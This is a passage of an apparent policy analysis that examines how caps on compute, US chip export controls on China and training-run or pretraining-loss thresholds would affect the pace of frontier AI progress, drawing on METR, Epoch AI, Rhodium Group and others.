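The forecasts use OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress they require falls in the slow period.

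If the returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the data weakly suggests, delays get even longer, and a one-week time horizon comes seven years late instead of two. Later data may not quickly show whether returns are diminishing, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

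*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* falls between the two models. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that more investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown. Investment can have this effect only if something other than compute, such as researchers' time, can produce better algorithms.

### Replacing experiments with researchers

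A lab with fewer chips could hire more researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They represent research effort with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

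The table shows what the formula predicts if a cap cuts research compute to a tenth and the two inputs have equal weight:

| σ | Research effort with the same staff | Staff needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. A lab that responds by buying far more compute per employee is treating compute and staff as substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

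Their second model accounts for frontier AI models getting larger. An experiment at close to full scale takes more compute each year, so this version replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which depends on research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

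The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 observations, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every lab spent a third as much on it as on training. Under that assumption the number of near-frontier experiments stays constant, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu found that OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024, which casts further doubt on the one-third ratio.

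Even if the second model is right, some caps would still leave researchers enough compute for experiments. If a cap cuts a lab's training runs and its research compute by the same factor, the lab can run as many experiments as before by shrinking each one in proportion to its largest training run. It could no longer test ideas at the scale of an uncapped competitor's models, but it could still test them at the scale of the models it can train.

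### When AI systems do the research

The case that labour can substitute for compute is stronger if AI systems can supply the labour. In late 2026 METR studied how much of it they were supplying at Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

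They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

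METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding of acceleration also concerns a lab whose compute was still growing quickly, so it does not show that the acceleration would continue under a cap.

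Tadepalli argues that compute explains more of the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Accounting for such an increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, and Tadepalli takes this as a reason to restrict R&D compute. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because compute for experiments is separate from compute for training. But Tadepalli infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR had access to internal data.

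Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must work for the overall pace of progress to double. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to around ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report, but Cotra considers it very uncertain.

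Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, uses a similar formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of R&D is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of R&D without more compute. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa estimated that coding agents had made researchers about 2.5 times as productive by mid-2026, or less if much of the new code was padding or not very useful.

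The same formula shows how much AI labour it would take to offset a cap. Kwa estimates that compute grows threefold a year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6. If a cap stopped that growth, researchers would have to become about 2.5 times as productive every year to compensate. Kwa estimates that the total contribution of coding agents by mid-2026 would offset about one year of frozen compute. A tenfold speed-up of the kind Cotra describes would offset about two and a half years.

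AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats compute for running these systems, compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. If a cap limits a developer's chips, running more of these systems leaves fewer chips for the experiments they propose.

A cut in R&D compute therefore removes a larger share of research input from an automated lab than from one with human researchers. With human researchers, cutting compute to a tenth reduces research input by a factor of 2.8 in Greenblatt's formula, because the staff remain. If AI systems do all the research, the same cut reduces both labour and experiments to a tenth, so research input falls by a factor of ten. The automated lab may still be faster than the human-staffed one after the cut, if AI labour had already increased its research input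 several-fold.

Better methods can partly reverse this loss. When models need less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI systems that do research, and these may find further improvements. Some researchers think this loop could produce a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning explosive progress without more chips. In that case, a freeze on compute would not stop progress from accelerating.

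Whitfill and Wu work out when this would happen, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation of the time-horizon model, it depends on σ and on λ/β, which compares the benefit of more research with how quickly ideas get harder to find:

- If compute and labour are good substitutes (σ above 1), λ/β has to be greater than 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, λ/β has to be greater than 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8.
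- If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments prevents an explosion unless ideas get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI is just below the threshold for good substitutes and well below the one in Greenblatt's formula. If it is right, an automated lab under a freeze would keep improving, but at a declining rate. With a slightly higher estimate and a σ of 2.58, the rate would rise instead.

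The calculation also counts only how many AI researchers a lab can run. If better algorithms also make each of them a better scientist, the feedback is stronger. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in capability separately from gains in efficiency, but leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training could stop the feedback. METR's data from Anthropic cannot show how much such a shortage would matter, because the company was adding AI labour and compute at the same time.

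## Checking the prediction against the chip controls on China

The US chip controls on China are the nearest thing to a real test of a compute cap. For four years they have limited the chips that capable Chinese labs could buy, while American labs could buy as many as they could afford. If compute matters as much as the formulas imply, Chinese models should trail American ones by a fairly steady margin that grows when the US tightens the controls.

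The chip controls are an imperfect test of the prediction, because nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips. Some of the difference in compute between American and Chinese labs would exist without the controls, because American companies are spending enormous sums on data centres. Chinese companies have also smuggled or rented chips that Washington wanted to deny them. An analyst therefore has to work out how much compute Chinese labs lacked before asking how the shortage affected their progress.

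### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it changed the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had slowed to comply, such as DeepSeek's H800s, and required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the new threshold (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, 2023). The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 because the withdrawal of a later rule had left it unclear (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

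That later rule was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls further. It began to review applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

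### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 as a way to stop companies getting round the controls through remote computing in third countries.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts it at about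 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

This is a tight limit for training. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 750 chips could repeat V3's pretraining in about five months, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years at 40% utilisation. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a lab could still rent smaller amounts of compute at several unconnected sites, enough for many experiments or for serving customers.

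The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Most of the rule's effect on training has therefore not happened yet, although customers and investors have reacted. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

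### How much compute China has had

About 70% of the world's AI compute comes from the United States and 10% from China, according to a tracker described in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). A researcher interviewed for the same Bloomberg broadcast divided China's domestic stock into three roughly equal parts: Chinese-made chips, foreign chips imported legally, and foreign chips obtained by evading the controls.

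The last third is the least certain. Malaysia's exports of servers to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct sales, according to customs data. Smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. It may then have fallen because of stricter rules, or smugglers may have become better at hiding it. Prices for restricted chips inside China have risen, which suggests the chips are harder to get. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China.

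Enforcement was slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US policy, cites reports that the Commerce Department delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months. The department blacklisted the company on 23 November.

China's own chips have not filled the gap. Huawei, the country's best-known maker of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total compute output is about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028, as Chinese factories expand, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory, but it should get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which would leave its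 output about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with the division into thirds. If Chinese-made chips provide a third of China's 10% share of the world's AI compute, they make up about 3% of the world total, but Huawei's output in 2026 is only about half a percent of Nvidia's. Other Chinese chipmakers and chips from earlier years may explain part of the difference.

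Even so, the largest domestic sites are big enough to train a strong model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in November 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The 2026 figure is about 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but two and a half times the 32,500 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

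A whole research programme needs much more compute than its final training run. At the ratios of research compute to final-run compute found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a lab planning a final run of 10^26 FLOP would need 57,000 to 134,000 H100s for a year, so a single lab could use the entire Horinger site.

Huawei's chips are also harder to use than this comparison suggests. H100-equivalents compare chips with the H100 by peak speed in 8-bit operations, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, so they don't account for software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and buggy. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, and to train on domestic ones at extra cost when they have to.

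DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for part of its training and to serve its models, according to Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips (Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*).

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad because cloud providers do not publish it, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026. The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, a leading model that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July. Rhodium Group tries to count all the compute available to Chinese firms and puts the American advantage at about sixfold before any further tightening of the controls.

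### How far Chinese models lag

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the ECI has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months (Epoch AI).

More recent estimates are shorter. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used early benchmark results to calculate a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for the model, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, had an ECI of 160.

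A gap in points can be turned into months. The leading ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 4.5 points take almost four months. Adding the 37 days gives a lag of about five months. By finding the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3, scaling01 got a similar result:

| Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 | 7 |
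| ECI, Kimi K3 against the nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| ECI, fitted trends for both countries | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 against the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, fitted trends for both countries | 2.9 |

The choice of index changes the answer more than the choice of method does. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems. These skills are easy to train with RL, and Anthropic's accusations about distillation concern them in particular. The ECI gives more weight to tests that separate strong models, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, on that test.

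Tests chosen by the developer are even less reliable. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Of these benchmarks, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested the handling of long texts or cybersecurity.

SPAR, a research programme that compared 447 models, found that the gap between US and Chinese models varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. Labs reported scores about 5 percentage points higher than independent testers did, by a similar margin in both countries. Although the performance gap had not largely closed on the ECI, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that it had, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026).

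Measuring the lag in months can also mislead, because the lag shrinks when the frontier advances faster, even if the gap in capability stays the same. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points and four months (Epoch AI). At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two averages need not match exactly, but the frontier seems to have been advancing faster than its long-run rate.

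Measuring the American lead from public announcements understates it, because companies can use models internally before announcing them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had used a version since 24 February. Using Anthropic's own index, scaling01 estimated an ECI of 161 for Mythos Preview and projected that Chinese models would reach this score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Counting from February would add six weeks. Projections based only on Moonshot and Z.ai, which are improving faster, give a gap of a little under nine months.

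The five-month lag is how long ago American labs passed Kimi K3's level, while the nine to eleven months is a forecast of how long a Chinese lab will need to match the best American model of the day. The two would be equal if progress and the gap were both steady. The forecast is longer because Mythos was a large jump.

Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. But scaling01 believes American labs spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month to the true gap.

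### Comparing the lag with the compute gap

If the compute gap stays at sixfold, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves sixfold a year, the lag formula gives 6.8 months. The observed average is seven months. The formula gives about nine months if efficiency improves threefold a year and about six if it improves tenfold, so the observed lag is broadly consistent with the prediction.

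The close match is partly luck. Rhodium Group's ratio compares whole countries, but capability depends on the compute that individual labs can use. The formula also leaves out distillation. If distilling American models had cut Chinese labs' compute needs threefold, a sixfold gap would have been effectively twofold, and the formula would have predicted a lag of under three months. Either distillation saved less compute than that on broad ability, or something else held the labs back, such as learning the leaders' methods late or using their chips less efficiently.

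In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether a lab could overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A better method narrows the gap only if it helps the weaker lab more. If both labs become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

Labs short of compute may invent better methods. They have a strong reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several. But the leading labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

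Copying helps the follower, but leaders also copy, especially from open models. Even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to move ahead. That leaves distillation, which Epoch AI thinks narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

Epoch AI concluded that a lab with a tenth of the compute probably cannot keep up at the frontier, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change this. It also guessed, with low confidence, that the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute had not changed much, which would explain why the lag had stayed roughly constant.

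The evidence for that guess is weak. Epoch AI had no good data on total budgets, and the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Labs also adopted reasoning models at different times, which changed their scores for reasons unrelated to compute. The evidence does count against the idea that Chinese labs were steadily overtaking American ones with far fewer chips. In Epoch AI's article, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, says the gap may be "actually widening".

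### The delays of November 2026

The first reports of delays appeared within days of the new rule. The most detailed account is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources. Tencent and Alibaba commented publicly when they announced their results, as Ganglani reported in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026).

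| Company | Position in late November 2026 | Forecast | Source of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Had not released GLM-5.5, which it had planned for November | Release by the end of the year, or in early 2027 or later because of the new rule | Anonymous |
| Moonshot | No delay reported | 12 months or more between major models, instead of 6, if it loses all overseas compute | Anonymous |
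| Tencent | No missed date reported | Longer training for the next Hunyuan model | Its president, Martin Lau |
| Alibaba | No missed date reported | Cloud growth of 30% to 45%, then at least 50% by 2028; too early to judge the effect on its Qwen models | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu |

Only Z.ai had missed a target, and that target is known only from anonymous sources. The new rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay, because it took effect in the second half of November and gives existing services 90 days. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American labs' better safeguards against distillation.

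Evidence like this could separate the effect of distillation from the effect of chips, because Z.ai lost access to its teacher models before it lost its rented compute. But the evidence is weak, because GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Z.ai had been building on, and such a large increase can cause delays by itself. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which uses the older 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the delay to GLM-5.5 will matter less.

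Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The switch suggests that Moonshot values having a teacher model. Safeguards at one or two companies may therefore delay a follower without stopping it.

Moonshot's own forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas compute, which has not happened. Under that forecast, Kimi K4 would arrive in mid-2027 instead of early 2027. Even if each new model came as close to the frontier on release as before, doubling the interval between models from six to 12 months would add three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier, because its newest model would be older on average.

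Lau's statement is more direct evidence than the anonymous forecasts because it came from a named executive telling investors about the company's own model. Lau said the restrictions limited both rented and owned compute (TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026)) and added, "It sets everyone back in China." Money was not the obstacle, since Tencent's third-quarter capital spending had risen more than sixfold in a year, to $12.2 billion. But US policy is a convenient explanation for any delay, and Lau gave no date that outsiders could check.

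Both companies expected less trouble running models than training them. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said its cloud business mainly ran existing models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. A limit on advanced chips may therefore slow the development of new models well before it affects the use of existing ones.

### Rival explanations of the record

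Anthropic reads the record as support for strict controls. It argues that evasion and distillation kept China's lag short, so closing those channels should lengthen it. The importance of rented chips for Kimi K3 and the reaction to the November rule are both consistent with that argument. But the argument is hard to disprove as long as evasion can explain every Chinese success, and it can be tested only when the channels are really closed.

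Epoch AI thinks compute is the main influence on who can compete at the frontier, and that Chinese labs have stayed about as far behind as before because they could still get a fairly constant share of it. It agrees with Anthropic that chips are important but doesn't assume that the government can cut off the supply. In April, Epoch AI expected that the gap would probably not narrow in the next two or three years, but it was much less sure about the longer run.

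Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has argued that China should keep access to the company's chips. In Rhodium Group's summary of the case, tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling to China, but some of its potential Chinese customers make similar points. Lau predicted that the controls would "speed up" the domestic chip industry, and said that Tencent's computing efficiency was improving quickly each year. Wu said that chips from Alibaba's own division, T-Head, could already train very large models.

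The claim about self-reliance is more convincing for the 2030s than for the next year or two. Wu expects T-Head's production to grow substantially in 2027 or 2028, and going by Epoch AI's memory figures, Huawei will still be about 100-fold behind Nvidia in 2028. As for the claim about efficiency, the shortage may not have caused Tencent's improvement, since labs with plenty of chips have also been getting more efficient.

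### What each reading predicts for 2027

Rhodium Group has estimated how the compute gap would change under two policies. Under the transactional policy, Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. Under the strict policy, the US government enforces the limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table adds the lag the formula gives for each ratio, again assuming that compute grows fourfold and efficiency improves sixfold each year.

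| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold (7 months) | 5-fold (6 months) | 3-fold (4 months) |
| Strict | 12-fold (9 months) | 17-fold (11 months) | 5-fold (6 months) |

On these assumptions, widening the compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold adds less than three months to the lag. By 2030, the growth of Chinese chip production matters as much as American policy. Rhodium Group thinks an outcome between the two policies is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

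Anthropic's forecast of a possible 12- to 24-month lead by 2028 is much more ambitious. By the formula, a 12-month lead requires a 24-fold gap in compute, more than even the strict scenario reaches. The forecast could still come true if safeguards against distillation worked, if better methods stopped spreading, or if American labs pulled ahead by using AI for research. Epoch AI also mentions the last possibility, since labs with more compute can run more AI systems as researchers. In any of these cases, chip controls would explain only part of the lead.

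Anthropic's reading therefore predicts that after the February deadline, the lag on the ECI will grow well beyond seven months if the government enforces the rule. Epoch AI's reading predicts a lag of seven to nine months, depending on how much compute Chinese labs lose. If Huang is right, the first strong models trained on Chinese chips should appear in 2027 and stay about as close to the frontier as their predecessors. Sun also sees such models as the thing to watch.

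A longer lag alone would not show that chips were the cause, because American labs are also tightening their safeguards. Comparing Chinese companies would help. Anthropic accuses both Alibaba and Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, but Alibaba has its own chips, while Moonshot depends heavily on rented ones. If Alibaba's Qwen keeps pace in 2027 while Moonshot's Kimi falls behind, the loss of compute is the more likely reason. The comparison is imperfect because Alibaba has reportedly also used Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre.

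## Choosing which compute to cap

The chip controls on China limit how many chips a rival can use in total. A government that wants to slow labs in its own country could instead limit the number of operations in a single training run, how low a model's pretraining loss may go, or the compute used for research. The choice determines which work slows down, how labs can get round the limit, and how long the limit stays effective.

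### Legal thresholds for a single run

Several laws use the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. None of these laws caps compute, since a lab that meets the duties may train as large a model as it likes.

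The number of models above a fixed threshold grows as labs spend more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI had projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027. Both forecasts extrapolate from earlier growth in training compute, and their counts for 10^26 now look high because most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that threshold.

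Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But one company's enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone, and a strong model trained efficiently could fall below it.

### What a FLOP count leaves out

In an article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI makes three objections to using training compute as a measure of capability.

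1. **Some operations add more capability than others.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, against 48% for GPT-4o, though its reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A simple total gives the two stages equal weight per operation.
2. **Labs use compute that the total omits.** For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as the pretraining budget. The EU counts synthetic data, but President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI did not. Neither the teacher behind a distilled model nor the reward models that grade attempts in RL usually appear in the count.
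3. **Capability also depends on what happens after training.** Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, gives a model tools and access to files, which makes it a much better programmer without any more training.

The first objection is probably weaker now that labs spend heavily on RL, whose early gains took unusually little compute. The other two still apply. A regulator could deal with the second by counting more kinds of compute, but not the third, because a count of training operations can't include tools that a customer adds later.

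Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. A lab knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and the same unit works for every company. Compute is therefore good enough for choosing which models to examine. A cap needs a more accurate measure because it forbids a run rather than triggering a review.

### Staying at the frontier below 10^26

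Kaplan also argues that, as AI makes researchers more productive, a developer that did not limit its own speed might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, according to 机器之心. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to fall to 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency improves threefold to tenfold a year, that reduction would offset only one or two years of better methods, and the threshold would then have to fall again.

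Each reduction in the threshold also brings in smaller companies. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The technology investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 that a draft bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A second test based on revenue, which California and New York both use, would exempt most startups, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

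If a government turned the 10^26 FLOP line into a cap, the cap would stop the largest planned runs, such as the one Anthropic has put off until January, which Nesov expects to take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. It would not limit the lab's experiments, so the lab could keep looking for better methods at full speed. The simple formula for a freeze, under which a lab keeps about 56% of its growth in effective compute, therefore fits this case better than it fits a limit on chips.

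The regulator would also have to define what counts as a single training run. A lab could stop just below the limit, release the model, and later resume its pretraining as a separate project. Counting all the compute used on a model since its pretraining first began would prevent this. It is also unclear what compute to count when a model is trained on another model's outputs, because training the teacher may have taken many times as much compute as training the student.

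### Run limits in a treaty

MIRI has proposed much lower limits. Its 2025 draft of an international agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the 10^24 FLOP limit.

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, however, training a model as capable as V3 would take less than 10^24 FLOP within about eight months. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into better training methods and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to complete 10^24 FLOP. The restriction on research matters most, because without it the limit on training runs would have to keep falling, and so would the size of cluster that inspectors had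 to find.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, another proposal for an international slowdown, would instead make AI research public. This is safe only if inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to use the published methods. backslashN argued that Anthropic's disclosure undermines the plan, since unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to be dangerous. Another commenter concluded only that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

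Nesov replied that the answer depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and 2026 methods are three times as efficient, a new model at that level would take about 10^26 FLOP. Finishing that run within a year would require at least 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding such a cluster today. If efficiency then improved sixfold a year for two years, about 220 chips would be enough.

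### Limiting pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss restricts how well a model can predict text, so labs can't get around it by using compute more efficiently in pretraining. Tenobrus, a METR staff member quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, preferred limiting loss to limiting compute for this reason.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

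*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage from the proposal in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, without knowing what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the rate of 0.156 a year that Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate of earlier years, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half. If OpenAI's recent pace continues, developers have until early 2027 to agree on a limit in that range before one of them crosses it.

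Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for research and forecasting, but gives three reasons why it makes a poor limit:

- **It misses gains from RL.** A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- **A lab can make its loss look worse at almost no cost.** It could change how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, falls near the end of training. It could also add a second training objective. Neither change need weaken the finished model, and customers do not pay for low loss. Making a model look weaker on a broad index such as the ECI is harder, because the lab has to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.
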